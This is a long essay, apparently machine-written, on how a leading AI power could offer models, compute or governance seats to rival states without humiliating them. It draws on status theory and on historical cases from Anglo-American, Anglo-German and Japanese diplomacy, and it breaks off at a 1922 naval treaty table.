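# Making AI benefit offers acceptable to rival powers through status and recognition

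## What status is and why it bears on an AI offer

Few countries develop artificial intelligence (AI) at the frontier, and the United States and China do most of that work. The leading state, called the AI leader here, may want the others to accept limits on how they build AI. In return, it may be willing to offer them access to models, computing power, a share of revenue or safety technology. This proposal is called a benefit offer.

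A government can turn down an AI benefit offer that would enrich its country because accepting it would publicly mark the country as the junior party. An economist would judge the offer by whether the recipient ends up better off than it would be without the deal, and that test misses this reason for refusing. If status is why a government refuses, offering more money may not help much. Changing who sits on the governing board, or how the announcement describes the recipient, might work better.

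Anxiety about rising powers predates AI, and *Status in World Politics* (Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, 2014) argues that its level is hard to explain if people care only about prosperity and basic security. If they did, accommodating a rising power should be as simple as changing voting rules and assigning new duties, and nobody should give up large gains from cooperation in a dispute over rank.

### Rank and membership

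Paul and colleagues define a state's status as collective beliefs about where it ranks on attributes that states value, such as wealth, coercive capability, culture and diplomatic clout. Because these beliefs are held by others, a state cannot award itself status, and an observer cannot determine it simply from economic output or the number of warheads. On their account, France received a permanent seat and a veto on the United Nations Security Council after the Second World War because the existing great powers treated it as one of themselves, although its material strength at the time would not have justified this. The political scientist Marina Duque measures status by the network of embassies between states and, according to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), addresses the many mismatches between what states own and how others regard them.

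One state recognises another when it accepts, in words or deeds, the other's claim to a certain standing and to the rights that go with it. Recognition usually takes a visible form, such as a state visit, a summit meeting, or a permanent seat or leadership post in an international organisation, and governments compete for these. Paul and colleagues observe that status-seeking states put their effort into things others can see, and they cite India's pursuit of a crewed moon landing while rural clinics lacked clean syringes.

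Status comes in two forms, rank and membership, and an AI leader can concede membership far more easily than rank. Rank is a position in an order, so one state moves up only if another moves down. At a National Academies workshop, the political scientist Steven Ward distinguished status from reputation on this basis, since many states can have a good reputation at once. Membership is a place in a recognised group, such as the sovereign states or the great powers, and a group can admit a newcomer without expelling anyone. A colony that becomes a state does not make statehood less valuable to the others. But groups stay small to protect the value of membership, because being a great power would mean nothing if every state were one. Members also continue to compete for position within the group. In *The Status of Status in World Politics* (2021), MacDonald and Parent argue that the standard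 definition of status conceals a contradiction between standing and membership. They also think scholars have focused so much on tracing conflict to status that they may have overlooked the conditions under which it helps states cooperate.

A leading state can admit a rival to the group of states that write the rules for advanced AI and still have the best models. But it cannot agree that the rival is first, and a rival that wants to equal it in capability is asking for part of its rank. Governments do not always disclose whether they want a place among the rule-makers or equal capability, and perhaps do not always know.

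### What states do about low standing

The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko draw on social identity theory, the view in social psychology that people take part of their identity from the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others. *Status Seekers* (2010) applied the theory to China and Russia after the Cold War, and their later book, *Quest for Status*, goes back as far as Catherine the Great's attempts to westernise Russia.

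They describe three responses to low status, which a review from Air University Press summarizes. In social mobility, a state copies the higher group in the hope of being admitted to it. In social competition, it tries to equal or beat that group. In social creativity, it recasts a supposed weakness as a strength or seeks standing on a different dimension.

Larson and Shevchenko's policy brief *Prestige Matters* (2010) traces all three strategies through recent history. In the 1990s the Clinton administration tied admission to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Group of Seven to progress toward liberal democracy and free markets. China and Russia enacted domestic reforms, grew frustrated at their continued exclusion, and began to compete with the United States for prestige. But Chinese missile tests in the Taiwan Strait frightened the region, and Russia could not find partners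 for an anti-American alignment. China then took up roles that did not challenge Washington, such as sponsoring the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and proposing a free-trade area with Southeast Asia. George W. Bush responded with formal summits and a "strategic dialogue" between senior officials.

Two pieces of advice in the brief apply directly to benefit offers. The first is that trade and investment do not by themselves settle conflicting political goals, whereas dialogues and summits can mark two states as political equals. The second is that the way a request is made can lead a state to refuse something it has reason to do. China had its own reasons to let its currency rise, such as fighting inflation and depending less on exports, and Larson and Shevchenko judged it more likely to act on those than to comply with humiliating demands from the US Congress or the International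 Monetary Fund (IMF).

It is unclear how firmly the three responses can be told apart. James Jungbok Lee, working with the same theory, argues that China has followed social creativity consistently since the era of Deng Xiaoping, which contradicts Larson and Shevchenko's finding that it turned to competition in the 1990s. If two readings of one country's policy can disagree this much, the typology is more useful for listing a state's possible responses than for predicting which one it will choose. Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, objects more fundamentally that such work applies findings about individual people to states as though each state were one person.

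The list of options is still useful. Competition is the response an AI leader has most reason to fear, since competing for standing in AI means building rival frontier systems, which is often what the leader hoped to discourage. Creativity looks more promising, but it works only if other governments admire the new field of achievement. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that this can happen because the rules of esteem among states change, and that green energy may become a field in which states compete for standing. Safety research could serve the same purpose only if governments came to value it similarly.

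### Accommodation, and the rights it concedes

Status accommodation is a policy of granting another power some of the standing, rights or roles it claims, in order to avoid conflict or win cooperation. Status denial is an act or rule by which others reject a power's claim to equal or higher standing. T. V. Paul, in *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics* (2016), distinguishes accommodation from peace, because two unequal powers can live at peace without any change in their standing. His scale runs from full accommodation, which brings a leading role in both security and economic affairs, through partial, regional and symbolic forms to none.

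Paul's *Global Peaceful Change and Accommodation of Rising Powers* (2017) distinguishes four kinds of accommodation. Normative accommodation is agreement between established and rising powers on the core ideas of the international order. Territorial accommodation is agreement on borders and spheres of influence. Economic and institutional accommodation give the rising power a place and a voice in the world's economic arrangements and governing bodies.

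A state can receive one kind of accommodation without the others. After 1945 the United States and its allies accommodated the Soviet Union institutionally but refused to do so economically. China's experience has been nearly the reverse. Paul wrote that by 2017 the world had been quite generous in accommodating China economically, but China held no large stake in the World Bank or the IMF, so it was creating parallel institutions. A benefit offer made up only of money and access would repeat this pattern. Paul does see value in economic accommodation, and credits the American opening of the 1970s with making China's policy of "peaceful rise" possible. He denies that accommodating a power means letting it take over the leading position. He also distinguishes accommodation from appeasement, which he says generally arises when the state making demands does not stop where it was supposed to.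 A leading state that is bargaining with a rival cannot be sure in advance which of the two it is engaged in.

His favourite example of success is the 2005 nuclear agreement between the United States and India, which freed India from sanctions and gave it the status it had sought. To reach it, Washington had to abandon a strict non-proliferation policy and treat India as a nuclear weapons state, as Paul and colleagues note. The case shows that granting recognition can require a real concession. It is weaker evidence that recognition persuaded India, because the sanctions relief and the status came together.

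*Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* (Ward, 2020) gives the most exact account of which acts count as accommodation. States of a certain rank enjoy rights that other states lack, which Ward calls stratified rights. The theorist Hedley Bull gave the standard example, the right of great powers to take part in settling questions that affect the peace and security of the whole international system. On Ward's account, states accommodate another state when they behave in ways that signal that its claim to such rights is valid, and deny it status when they signal that the claim is invalid.

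Even a very large gift might do nothing for the recipient's standing. A leading AI power can ship chips to a client as readily as to a peer, so the shipment doesn't show which of the two the recipient is. A right to be consulted before the leading power trains its next system does show that the recipient is a peer, even if the consultation never changes a decision.

Ward traces the denial of status to three kinds of motive. Leaders may be anxious about their own state's position in the world. They may have interests unrelated to status that clash with the right another state claims. Or they may fear that granting the claim would discredit ideas that domestic or international order depends on. All three could stop a state that leads in AI from offering a rival a seat. It might fear losing its lead, or it might want to keep dangerous capabilities secure, which is hard to do when a rival is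 included. It might also have told its public that democracies should write the rules for AI. Ward suspects that the second and third motives have more to do with domestic politics than analysts tend to recognize.

### What an AI leader could give

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible gifts by their place in the production of AI. The leader could share the resources used in development: computing power, technical talent, data, and information about how developers train their models. It could share access to finished systems through applications, through an interface that lets other software call the model, or by releasing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Or it could share the proceeds. Companies might pledge in advance to give away part of any extreme profits, an idea known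 as the Windfall Clause, or governments might tax AI profits and pay into foreign aid or a global fund.

These gifts differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A provider can cut off cloud computing or model access at any time, but nobody can recall model weights once they have spread. Cash is the most flexible for the recipient, who can spend it on things unrelated to AI.

Dennis and colleagues write mostly about low- and middle-income countries and only briefly about rivals. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might consider restricted and conditional sharing with competitor states, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect such programmes to face greater political and security difficulties. They also warn that some models of AI competition predict that sharing technology will narrow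 the gap and lead a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Near the end of their report, they propose "sharing governance" as another form of benefit sharing. To show the need for it, they cite a UN count of membership in seven recent international AI governance initiatives. Only Group of Seven members belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. They have citizens of developing countries in mind, but a great power could also want a share in governance for reasons of rank.

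Sharing benefits leaves the relative power of giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while sharing power shifts it toward the recipient. A role in governance can share power, for instance by giving the recipient a say in whether the leader may deploy its most advanced models. The distinction is not sharp, because a large, irrevocable stream of revenue also makes a state stronger. A rival that fears the leader will one day be strong enough to break its promises may insist on a share of power, because benefits alone would not protect it.

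### Four ways to change what acceptance signals

An AI leader who wants to protect a rival's standing has four main instruments. The first is a co-governance seat, a formal place in a body that makes decisions about AI. How much power the leader gives up depends on the voting rules, since a seat with only the right to speak confers little more than status, while a veto gives the rival real power.

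The parties to a joint institution found and run it together, so the rival does not have to apply to join someone else's. Larson and Shevchenko recommended such institutions for China and Russia, proposing a working group on energy security and a consortium for economic development in Central Asia. They thought integrating into Western, value-based bodies such as NATO was impractical for states that wanted to keep a distinct identity.

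Face-saving framing uses wording, sequence or procedure to let a government accept terms without appearing to yield. For example, two states might announce matching commitments on the same day even though one had asked and the other had agreed. Shared credit means publicly attributing a joint achievement, such as a safety technique, to all the powers that took part. The leader gives up much less by offering framing and credit than by offering a seat with a vote, so a suspicious rival may give them less weight.

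### A rule for when a rival accepts

A small formula, offered purely as an illustration, shows how material benefit and standing might trade off. Let B be the material benefit of the offer to the rival, S the change in its standing if it accepts, w the weight its government puts on standing, and O the value of its best alternative, such as carrying on alone. The rival accepts if

B + wS > O.

Suppose B is 10, w is 2 and O is 7, and that accepting would lower the rival's standing by 2. The offer is then worth 10 − (2 × 2) = 6, less than the alternative, so the rival refuses even though it would have gained materially. The leader can soften the terms so that the loss of standing falls to 1, which raises the offer's value to 8, or it can keep the terms and raise B above 11.

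| Offer | B | S | B + 2S | O | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 10 | −2 | 6 | 7 | refuses |
| Same gift, softer terms | 10 | −1 | 8 | 7 | accepts |
| Larger gift, same loss of standing | 12 | −2 | 8 | 7 | accepts |
| Larger gift, greater loss of standing | 12 | −3 | 6 | 7 | refuses |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured w for any government. Scholars disagree about how much status explains, and therefore about whether w is large enough to matter. The rule also treats a state as a single decision-maker, which Ward objects to.

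The last row of the table shows a problem with the rule. The rule adds B and wS as though the leader could change one without changing the other, which may be false. A bigger gift can make the recipient look, and be, more dependent. Suppose each unit of benefit beyond 10 lowers S by k. Each extra unit then adds only 1 − wk to the value of the offer. If w is 2 and k is a quarter, half of each increase is lost, and the leader must raise B above 12 to succeed. If k is a half, further increases add nothing, so no gift is large enough. If k is more than a half, a larger gift makes refusal more likely.

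The worry has some basis. Dennis and colleagues describe how a state might come to rely on foreign AI systems for growth and public services, and how the provider could then threaten to withdraw them unless the state adopted certain policies. Conditions such as a ban on developing competing models would deepen the reliance. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, remark that the notion of "sharing" may itself mirror dependency, and they expect benefit sharing on its present course to reinforce the concentration of power. These claims all concern countries with little AI industry of their own. A rival with its own laboratories would depend less on any gift, so k might be smaller for it, though its government may also care more about appearing dependent.

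The link can also help the leader. If a joint body controls the terms of access, and the rival has a real vote in it, the leader can no longer cut off the supply alone. The rival gains standing from its seat and can rely more on the benefits continuing, which raises B without the leader offering more. But the leader gives up the power to withdraw the benefits alone, and that power may be what made it willing to share.

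## Britain's concessions to the United States and its rivalry with Germany, 1895–1914

Between 1895 and 1906 Britain, then the leading naval power, gave way to the United States in a series of disputes in the Americas. The two countries had fought two wars and come close to others, but by 1906 British governments no longer treated war with the United States as a serious possibility. Historians call this change the Anglo-American rapprochement. Over the same years Britain failed to settle its differences with Germany, another rising power, and the two went to war in 1914.

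Scholars of status often compare these cases because the established power and the period are the same. In a chapter of *How Enemies Become Friends* published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Charles Kupchan calls the Anglo-American case the only peaceful transition between leading powers on record. Schake (2017) agrees in *Safe Passage*. One success is little to generalise from, and the United States and Germany differed in many ways, so the comparison can count against some explanations but cannot prove any.

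### The Venezuelan boundary, 1895–1899

Britain and Venezuela had disputed the border of British Guiana for decades when Richard Olney, the US secretary of state, sent London a note in July 1895 demanding arbitration. The note, which historians call the Olney Corollary, invoked the Monroe Doctrine, the US policy since 1823 that European powers must not extend their control in the Americas. In it, Olney declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent".

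Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, did not answer until late November, when he denied that the doctrine bound Britain. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the United States should determine the boundary itself and resist any British encroachment beyond it. Both houses backed him unanimously, as Schake recounted in a talk on her book at the Henry Jackson Society (2018). She has no doubt that the United States would have lost a war with Britain.

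Salisbury still backed down. According to the encyclopedia entry *Venezuela Boundary Dispute*, he faced troubles in Europe and South Africa when he sent a conciliatory note recognising the broad American reading of the Monroe Doctrine. Ishmael (1998), in *The Trail Of Diplomacy*, dates the Anglo-American agreement on a proposed arbitration treaty to 12 November 1896. Venezuela signed the treaty the following February.

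Britain lost little land through the concession. Salisbury had objected that Venezuela claimed everything up to the Essequibo River, two-thirds of the colony, so an unrestricted arbitration would put long-settled districts at risk. Olney suggested that sixty years of occupation should count as ownership. The two governments settled on fifty and allowed the arbitrators to count political control of a district as well as settlement. These terms appear in the draft attached to *Mr. Olney to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, Olney's letter to the British ambassador. In October 1899 the tribunal awarded Britain most of the territory.

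By going to arbitration at Washington's demand, Britain gave up standing, because it accepted that the United States could intervene in a quarrel between a European power and an American republic. In Ward's terms, this was a stratified right, one that ordinary states do not have. The form of the arbitration also helped both governments at home. The Americans could say that Britain had submitted the whole disputed area to judges, while Salisbury could point to the fifty-year rule as protection for British settlers.

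Venezuela, on whose behalf Washington had acted, had little say. Under the draft treaty, US Supreme Court judges would name two arbitrators and senior British judges would name two more. These four would choose a fifth, or the King of Sweden and Norway would if they could not agree. The final treaty let Venezuela's president name one of the American pair, and he chose the US Chief Justice, so no Venezuelan sat on the tribunal. Venezuela accepted the award and helped mark out the boundary, as Guyana argues in its memorial to the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2022). Venezuela later rejected the award, and the dispute reached the court more than a century after the arbitrators ruled.

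### The war with Spain and the canal, 1898–1901

Britain was officially neutral in the Spanish-American War of 1898 and helped the United States mainly by holding back. In the Carnegie Council's *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations, with Michelle Murray* (2019), a discussion of her book, the political scientist Michelle Murray points to Britain's refusal to mediate on behalf of the European powers. Salisbury's ministry privately sought President McKinley's approval before urging peace, according to *The Great Rapprochement*. Schake cites the memoirs of the American commander at Manila Bay, who thought his side could not have succeeded without the British.

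Britain gave up no territory or treaty rights in any of this. Spain lost Cuba, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines. The United States gained acknowledgement that it could fight a European monarchy and take its colonies without other powers supervising the result, a freedom that great powers claimed for themselves.

Britain did give up a legal right over a canal across Central America. Under the Clayton-Bulwer Treaty of 1850, neither country could control such a canal alone or fortify it. John Hay, by then secretary of state, and the British ambassador, Sir Julian Pauncefote, signed a new treaty in February 1900. It allowed the United States to build and manage a canal, but kept the ban on fortifications and invited other powers to join the arrangement.

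The US Senate approved the treaty that December with three amendments. According to Infoplease's *Hay-Pauncefote Treaties*, these would have cancelled the 1850 treaty, provided for fortification of the canal and removed the article inviting other powers to join. Britain refused to ratify the amended text. But in November 1901 it signed a second treaty that replaced the 1850 agreement, dropped the ban on fortifications, gave the United States full control of the canal and made it the sole guarantor of the canal's neutrality.

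Within a year, Britain had agreed to nearly everything it had rejected. This was an almost pure case of face-saving framing, because the procedure had changed more than the substance. The Senate had tried to cancel a British treaty right by its own vote, whereas the second treaty ended that right by agreement between the two governments. The treaty's preamble also preserved the "general principle" of neutralization from 1850, in the official text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO 1902).

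British shipowners lost little, because ships of all nations would use the canal on equal terms. Canada, however, lost leverage in its dispute over the Alaskan border. Its ministers had wanted Britain to withhold agreement on the canal until the United States gave ground on the border, but in 1900 the British government chose to handle the two issues separately.

### Alaska and the naval withdrawal, 1903–1906

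The Klondike gold rush of the late 1890s made the Alaskan border more important, because miners reached the goldfields through inlets on the disputed coast. The United States had inherited Russia's side of an 1825 treaty with Britain, which placed the line along a mountain crest parallel to the coast and nowhere more than ten marine leagues (about 56 kilometres) from the ocean. The Americans measured from the heads of the inlets, which left Canada without access to the sea there. Canada wanted the line to cut across the inlets, which would have given it harbours.

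Britain and the United States agreed in January 1903 to send the Alaska boundary dispute to a tribunal. The convention, reprinted in the United Nations' *The Alaska Boundary Case* (1903), required "six impartial jurists of repute", three from each side, who would swear an oath and decide by majority. President Theodore Roosevelt chose Secretary of War Elihu Root, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, and George Turner of Washington State as the American members.

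The Canadian government objected that these men did not fit the description. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, told the House of Commons in April that Britain had ratified the treaty before officially receiving the American names (Hansard, 1903). Canada still nominated two members and asked London to secure Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England, as the third.

The size of the panel mattered as much as its membership. A majority of the six members was four, so the United States could not lose if Roosevelt's three American appointees held firm. At worst, the panel would split three to three, leaving the United States in possession of most of the coast. To win, each side needed a vote from the other, and Alverstone was the member most likely to switch. As a judge, he could make a concession that a British minister would have had to defend as policy. Roosevelt also put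 pressure on British ministers by letting them learn privately that he would have the boundary drawn unilaterally if the tribunal failed.

The six members agreed on where the line began and on part of its course. On the main disputes Alverstone voted with the Americans, and on 20 October 1903 the United States won an unbroken strip of coast, though Canada kept two of the four disputed islands in the south. The Canadian members refused to sign. In a protest quoted in History Weblog's *Diplomatic victory for USA* (2020), they said that the mountain line gave the Americans nearly all the disputed land, and that they did not consider the findings on the line or the islands to be judicial. According to the same account, Alverstone thought it beneath his dignity to reply, while Roosevelt hailed "the greatest diplomatic victory of our times". Roosevelt's boast made it harder for anyone in London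 to present the award as an ordinary legal ruling.

Britain's concession over the Alaska boundary hurt Canada. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alaska Boundary Dispute* describes a wave of anti-British feeling there and reports that Prime Minister Sir Wilfrid Laurier concluded that Canada could hardly defend its rights abroad without the power to make its own treaties. The dispute may have hurt the United States a little too, since the entry suggests that resentment over Alaska contributed to Canadian voters' rejection of free trade with the Americans in 1911.

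Britain withdrew naval forces from the western Atlantic without a treaty or tribunal. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in October 1904, began concentrating its battleships in European waters. The Admiralty cut the North American squadron to a small force of cruisers and scaled back the dockyards at Halifax and at Esquimalt on the Pacific coast. By 1906 the last regular British garrisons had left both ports, and Canada took over their defence. Britain asked Washington for nothing in return and presented the change as an efficiency measure.

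The loss of standing became visible in January 1907, when an earthquake destroyed Kingston, Jamaica, and American warships arrived before British ones and landed men. The governor sent a sarcastic letter telling them to leave, and London made him withdraw it.

### Germany's claims, 1898–1912

German leaders also wanted others to treat their country as a world power. Murray argues that rising powers cannot know whether others will accept them, so they try to look like great powers by doing the visible things great powers do. Around 1900 that meant owning battleships and controlling territory overseas. Germany's navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and the law of 1900 doubled the figure to 38. Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy minister who designed both laws, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain could not fight it without risking its position against other rivals. He did not expect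 to match the Royal Navy ship for ship.

Britain and Germany discussed an alliance several times between 1898 and 1901. Chamberlain raised the idea with the German ambassador in the spring of 1898. Bernhard von Bülow, the German foreign secretary, put off the proposal because he expected Britain to need Germany more as British quarrels with France and Russia worsened. In 1901 German diplomats wanted Britain to join the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. Salisbury refused because he thought defending the German and Austrian frontiers against Russia would be a heavier burden than any Germany would carry for Britain.

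Britain made smaller concessions to Germany. In 1898 it agreed secretly with Germany on how to divide Portugal's African colonies if Portugal had to give them up, and in 1899 it gave up its claims in Samoa. *Accommodation and containment* (2016), a chapter in a volume edited by T. V. Paul, finds that British leaders first accommodated Germany and only later turned to containing it. It also points out that a government can accept a rising power as a great power and still try to limit its growth.

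By 1907 attitudes in London had hardened. In a memorandum introduced by Classics of Strategy, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe compared Germany's conduct to that of a professional blackmailer and argued that firmness would win German respect sooner than concessions. The National Interest's *China Is Not Germany Before World War I* explains that Crowe thought Germany might become just as dangerous by growing without a plan to dominate Europe as with one, so British policy should be the same either way. On that reasoning, no German assurance about its intentions could have earned a concession.

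The last serious attempt at a settlement came in February 1912, when Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin. John Röhl's *Doomed to failure* (2014) shows that German leaders interpreted the visit differently. Kaiser Wilhelm II believed that fear of his fleet had made the British seek an agreement. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had told him that an agreement would bring Germany a large colonial empire in Africa and split Britain from France and Russia. Tirpitz suspected a trick to stop the fleet's expansion. He considered the fleet the only means of making Britain accept "equal rights" for Germany throughout the world.

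Britain and Germany each published a version of the 1912 talks in 1915, when each wanted to blame the other for the war. A New Zealand newspaper summarised both versions under the headline *Diplomacy of 1912*, and they agree on the main exchange. Germany asked Britain to promise "benevolent neutrality" if Germany were drawn into a war in which it was not the aggressor. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, would promise only that Britain would not make an unprovoked attack on Germany or join any combination of powers that aimed to do so. The Germans replied that civilised states already owed each other as much. They finally asked for British neutrality in any war "forced upon Germany", and Grey declined because he feared for Britain's friendships with other powers.

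The British also objected that the duty of neutrality would not apply where it conflicted with existing agreements. Germany had formal alliances and could still fight for its partners, but Britain had only informal understandings with France and Russia and would have had to stand aside. London came to believe that Bethmann Hollweg would recommend giving up the essence of a new navy bill only in return for a guarantee of absolute neutrality. The talks lapsed and the bill went ahead.

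### Why Britain treated the two differently

The reason Britain and the United States stayed at peace matters for any attempt to use recognition between powers that have little in common. Schake told her London audience that she would not bet on a peaceful transition with China, because the United States and China lack the sense of sameness that Britain and the United States had. Murray also sees little basis for a shared identity, although before 2016 she thought climate change might provide a common cause. She adds that American engagement with China never amounted to recognition, since it aimed to bring China into an order that the United States had designed and led. If a common identity kept the peace after 1895, a leading power today cannot reproduce that by giving a rival seats in international institutions. Strategy may instead have been the main cause, in which case cultural distance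 matters less, but recognition may matter less too.

Murray notes that the United States built a battle fleet very quickly and, by an estimate she takes from the political scientist Dale Copeland, seized seven or eight times as much territory as Germany did. Yet Britain treated the United States as legitimate and Germany as a threat, which is hard to explain if established powers simply react to aggression. Murray attributes the difference to diplomats, who began during the Venezuelan crisis to describe Britain and the United States as members of one Anglo-Saxon community. After that, the two countries' disputes became negotiable.

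Her account of why Germany built battleships fits Tirpitz's talk of equal rights well, but her account of Britain's response is less convincing. She holds that Germany's battleship programme was never open to negotiation, but the two governments discussed it in 1912, and the talks failed over what Britain should promise in exchange. She also gives little weight to the fleets' locations. Germany kept its fleet in the North Sea, close to the English coast, while the American fleet was an ocean away.

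Kupchan gives identity a later role. He argues that peace between rivals starts when a state with too many enemies makes a unilateral concession to one of them. The two then trade acts of restraint, their societies grow closer, and finally their leaders and popular culture spread a story of kinship. He thinks this requires cultural commonality, which people can construct, but not democracy. Srdjan Vucetic, who wrote *The Anglosphere*, puts race at the centre. He argues in *The Anglosphere, Part Two*, written for The Disorder of Things, that Anglo-Saxonism let British and American elites see themselves as united and superior to everyone else, with lasting effects on the international order.

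Several facts fit these accounts badly. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its main colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and none of the three was Anglo-Saxon. Ideas of racial kinship could also include Germany. Chamberlain called for an understanding between the Teutonic race and the two branches of the Anglo-Saxon race in a speech at Leicester in November 1899, and Bülow answered coolly. English-speaking Canadians, who were British subjects and had as good a claim to kinship as any American, were on the losing side of the Alaska boundary dispute.

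*Seizing the day or passing the baton?* (2016), another chapter in Paul's volume, finds that the dream of "Anglo-America" was far more British than American. The Senate's record supports this, as it rejected a general arbitration treaty with Britain in 1897 and rewrote the canal treaty in 1900.

Kupchan argues that a sense of cultural difference eventually prevented a lasting partnership between Britain and Japan. Stacie Goddard, reviewing his book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), suggests that Britain may instead have ended the partnership to accommodate American hostility towards Japan.

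Goddard's larger criticism is that identity did little in the Anglo-American case, even in Kupchan's own account. Britain was overstretched and could not hold the Western Hemisphere, so it ceded the region to the United States. Talk of Anglo-Saxon bonds may have helped win public support for the retreat, but she doubts that it caused it. Her argument is close to the realist view that states respond mainly to power and threats, and it explains a good deal. Britain began making concessions when Salisbury had trouble in South Africa, and it brought its navy home as the German fleet grew. Its settlements with Japan, France and Russia look like part of the same effort to reduce the number of its possible enemies.

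Overstretch alone does not explain which rivals Britain appeased. In 1898, the year it made it easier for the United States to fight Spain, Britain forced France to back down at Fashoda on the upper Nile. Britain had an army in the area, and Persuasion's *In Rivalry, Magnanimity?* notes that the French foreign minister decided he could not defy Britain and Germany at the same time. Britain conceded to the rival that would have been harder to resist, as a realist would expect.

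Realists have a harder time explaining why Britain made concessions to the United States, which by the 1890s had a larger economy than Britain or Germany. A government that judged rivals by their potential power should have feared the United States most. Distance is part of the explanation, because American power did not threaten the British Isles, but it does not explain why so many people in Britain welcomed the concessions. Schake reports that some 350 members of Parliament signed an open letter in favour of settling all future disputes with the United States by arbitration.

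Schake combines the two kinds of explanation. By the late nineteenth century Britain faced three rising powers: Japan, Germany and the United States. The United States looked the safest, partly because it and Britain had been growing more alike since the 1870s, as Britain extended the vote and Americans came to think of their westward expansion in imperial terms. This similarity left room for compromise in a crisis.

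Her account fits Britain's choice among its rivals better than identity or overstretch does alone, but it too fits the timing poorly. Congress voted unanimously for a confrontation in 1895, after Britain and the United States had been growing more alike for twenty years. She says that conflict between them was never a possibility after that, yet in 1903 Roosevelt was still threatening to impose his own boundary in Alaska. She herself reports that British officials worried after the First World War that the American navy could become a greater threat than Germany's had been.

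Strategy and distance seem to explain most of Britain's choice of which powers to accommodate. Recognition and kinship better explain how it accommodated them, and why British voters did not punish their governments for retreating. The influence of these factors is hard to measure because Britain was in decline and might have had to give up the same commitments anyway.

The two challengers also sought status in different ways, and this difference may matter more for an AI leader than kinship. The United States wanted a say in the affairs of its own hemisphere and control of a canal, and Britain could grant both without weakening its defences at home. Germany wanted a battle fleet in the North Sea, and in return for building it more slowly, it asked for a promise of British neutrality that might have left France to fight alone. Accepting either the fleet or the promise would have made Britain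 less safe, however the agreement was worded.

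## Japan's League seat, naval ratio and refused equality clause, 1919–1936

Japan came out of the First World War with much of the recognition that Germany had wanted before 1914. It attended the Paris Peace Conference as one of the five principal victors and held one of the four permanent seats on the League of Nations Council when the League began work in 1920. Yet between 1919 and 1924 the other leading powers declined to endorse an equality clause and limited Japan's battle fleet to three-fifths the size of the American and British ones, and the United States barred Japanese immigrants. Japan tolerated this for years, then left the League in 1933 and abandoned naval limits in 1936.

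### The equality clause

The Japanese government suspected from the start that racial prejudice would reduce the value of its League seat. According to Hatcho's *The League of Nations and the principle of racial equality*, a month before the peace conference the government told its delegates that Japan could not stay outside a league, and told them to seek a safeguard against the disadvantages of prejudice. Robert Lansing, the US secretary of state, and Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's closest adviser, both responded sympathetically to early soundings.

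An early draft of the clause, quoted in *Prelude to War*, would have ruled out distinctions "either in law or in fact" on account of race or nationality. Japan's delegates softened it when they met resistance. By 11 April 1919 they wanted only a phrase in the preamble to the League's covenant endorsing the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. The phrase no longer mentioned race and created no specific duty. The proposal concerned equality among League members, according to a note by the Carnegie Council (2019). Japan, which ruled Korea and Taiwan as colonies, did not mean to proclaim the equality of all peoples.

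Most of the commission drafting the covenant supported the equality clause, including France, Italy and Greece. Wilson, as chair, ruled that it needed a unanimous vote, so it failed. KQED notes that he had let several other matters pass without one. The strongest opposition came from Australia, whose prime minister, William Hughes, saw the clause as a threat to the policy of keeping out non-white immigrants and persuaded the British delegation to oppose it. Wilson wanted Britain in the League, and senators from the American South would have resented any challenge to race relations there.

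Ward used American refusals of Japan's claims to illustrate his account of status denial, and two of the motives he lists are evident here. Governments wanted to control immigration, and they feared discrediting the racial order at home. Neither motive depended on thinking Japan weak. Even if a leading power accepts that a rival belongs in the top rank, its own voters may not let it say so.

Japan's leaders cared less about the terms of immigration law than about racist rhetoric that threatened the country's standing as a great power, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japanese Exclusion and the American Labor Movement 1900 to 1924*. This made the softened clause riskier to refuse than a demand for open borders would have been, because a government can turn away migrants for economic reasons but has few respectable grounds for rejecting a general statement that nations are equal.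 The Australians could reply that Japan would later use the statement to attack their laws. Makino Nobuaki, Japan's spokesman, warned the other delegates that pride was among the "most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action".

Tokyo accepted the settlement anyway, because it wanted stable relations with its trading partners and the former German rights in the Chinese province of Shandong. Its League seat carried real responsibilities. 1914-1918-online's *League of Nations and Japan* (2021) records that Japanese diplomats sometimes presided over the Council, helped to settle European border disputes such as the one over Upper Silesia, and headed the Secretariat's political section. A Japanese jurist became president of the world court. But the Japanese press sometimes called the League a "European club", and the powers often settled their most serious business outside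 it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union, Japan's strongest neighbours in the Pacific, belonged to the League in the 1920s. A conference in Washington, not the League, decided the question of naval power, which mattered most to Japan's security.

### Sixty per cent or seventy

The conference ended in February 1922 with a treaty limiting capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The treaty capped the total tonnage each power could maintain as it replaced old ships, and limited any new ship to 35,000 tons. The text is printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States.

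| Power | Ceiling (tons) | Share of US ceiling | Number of 35,000-ton ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 5 |

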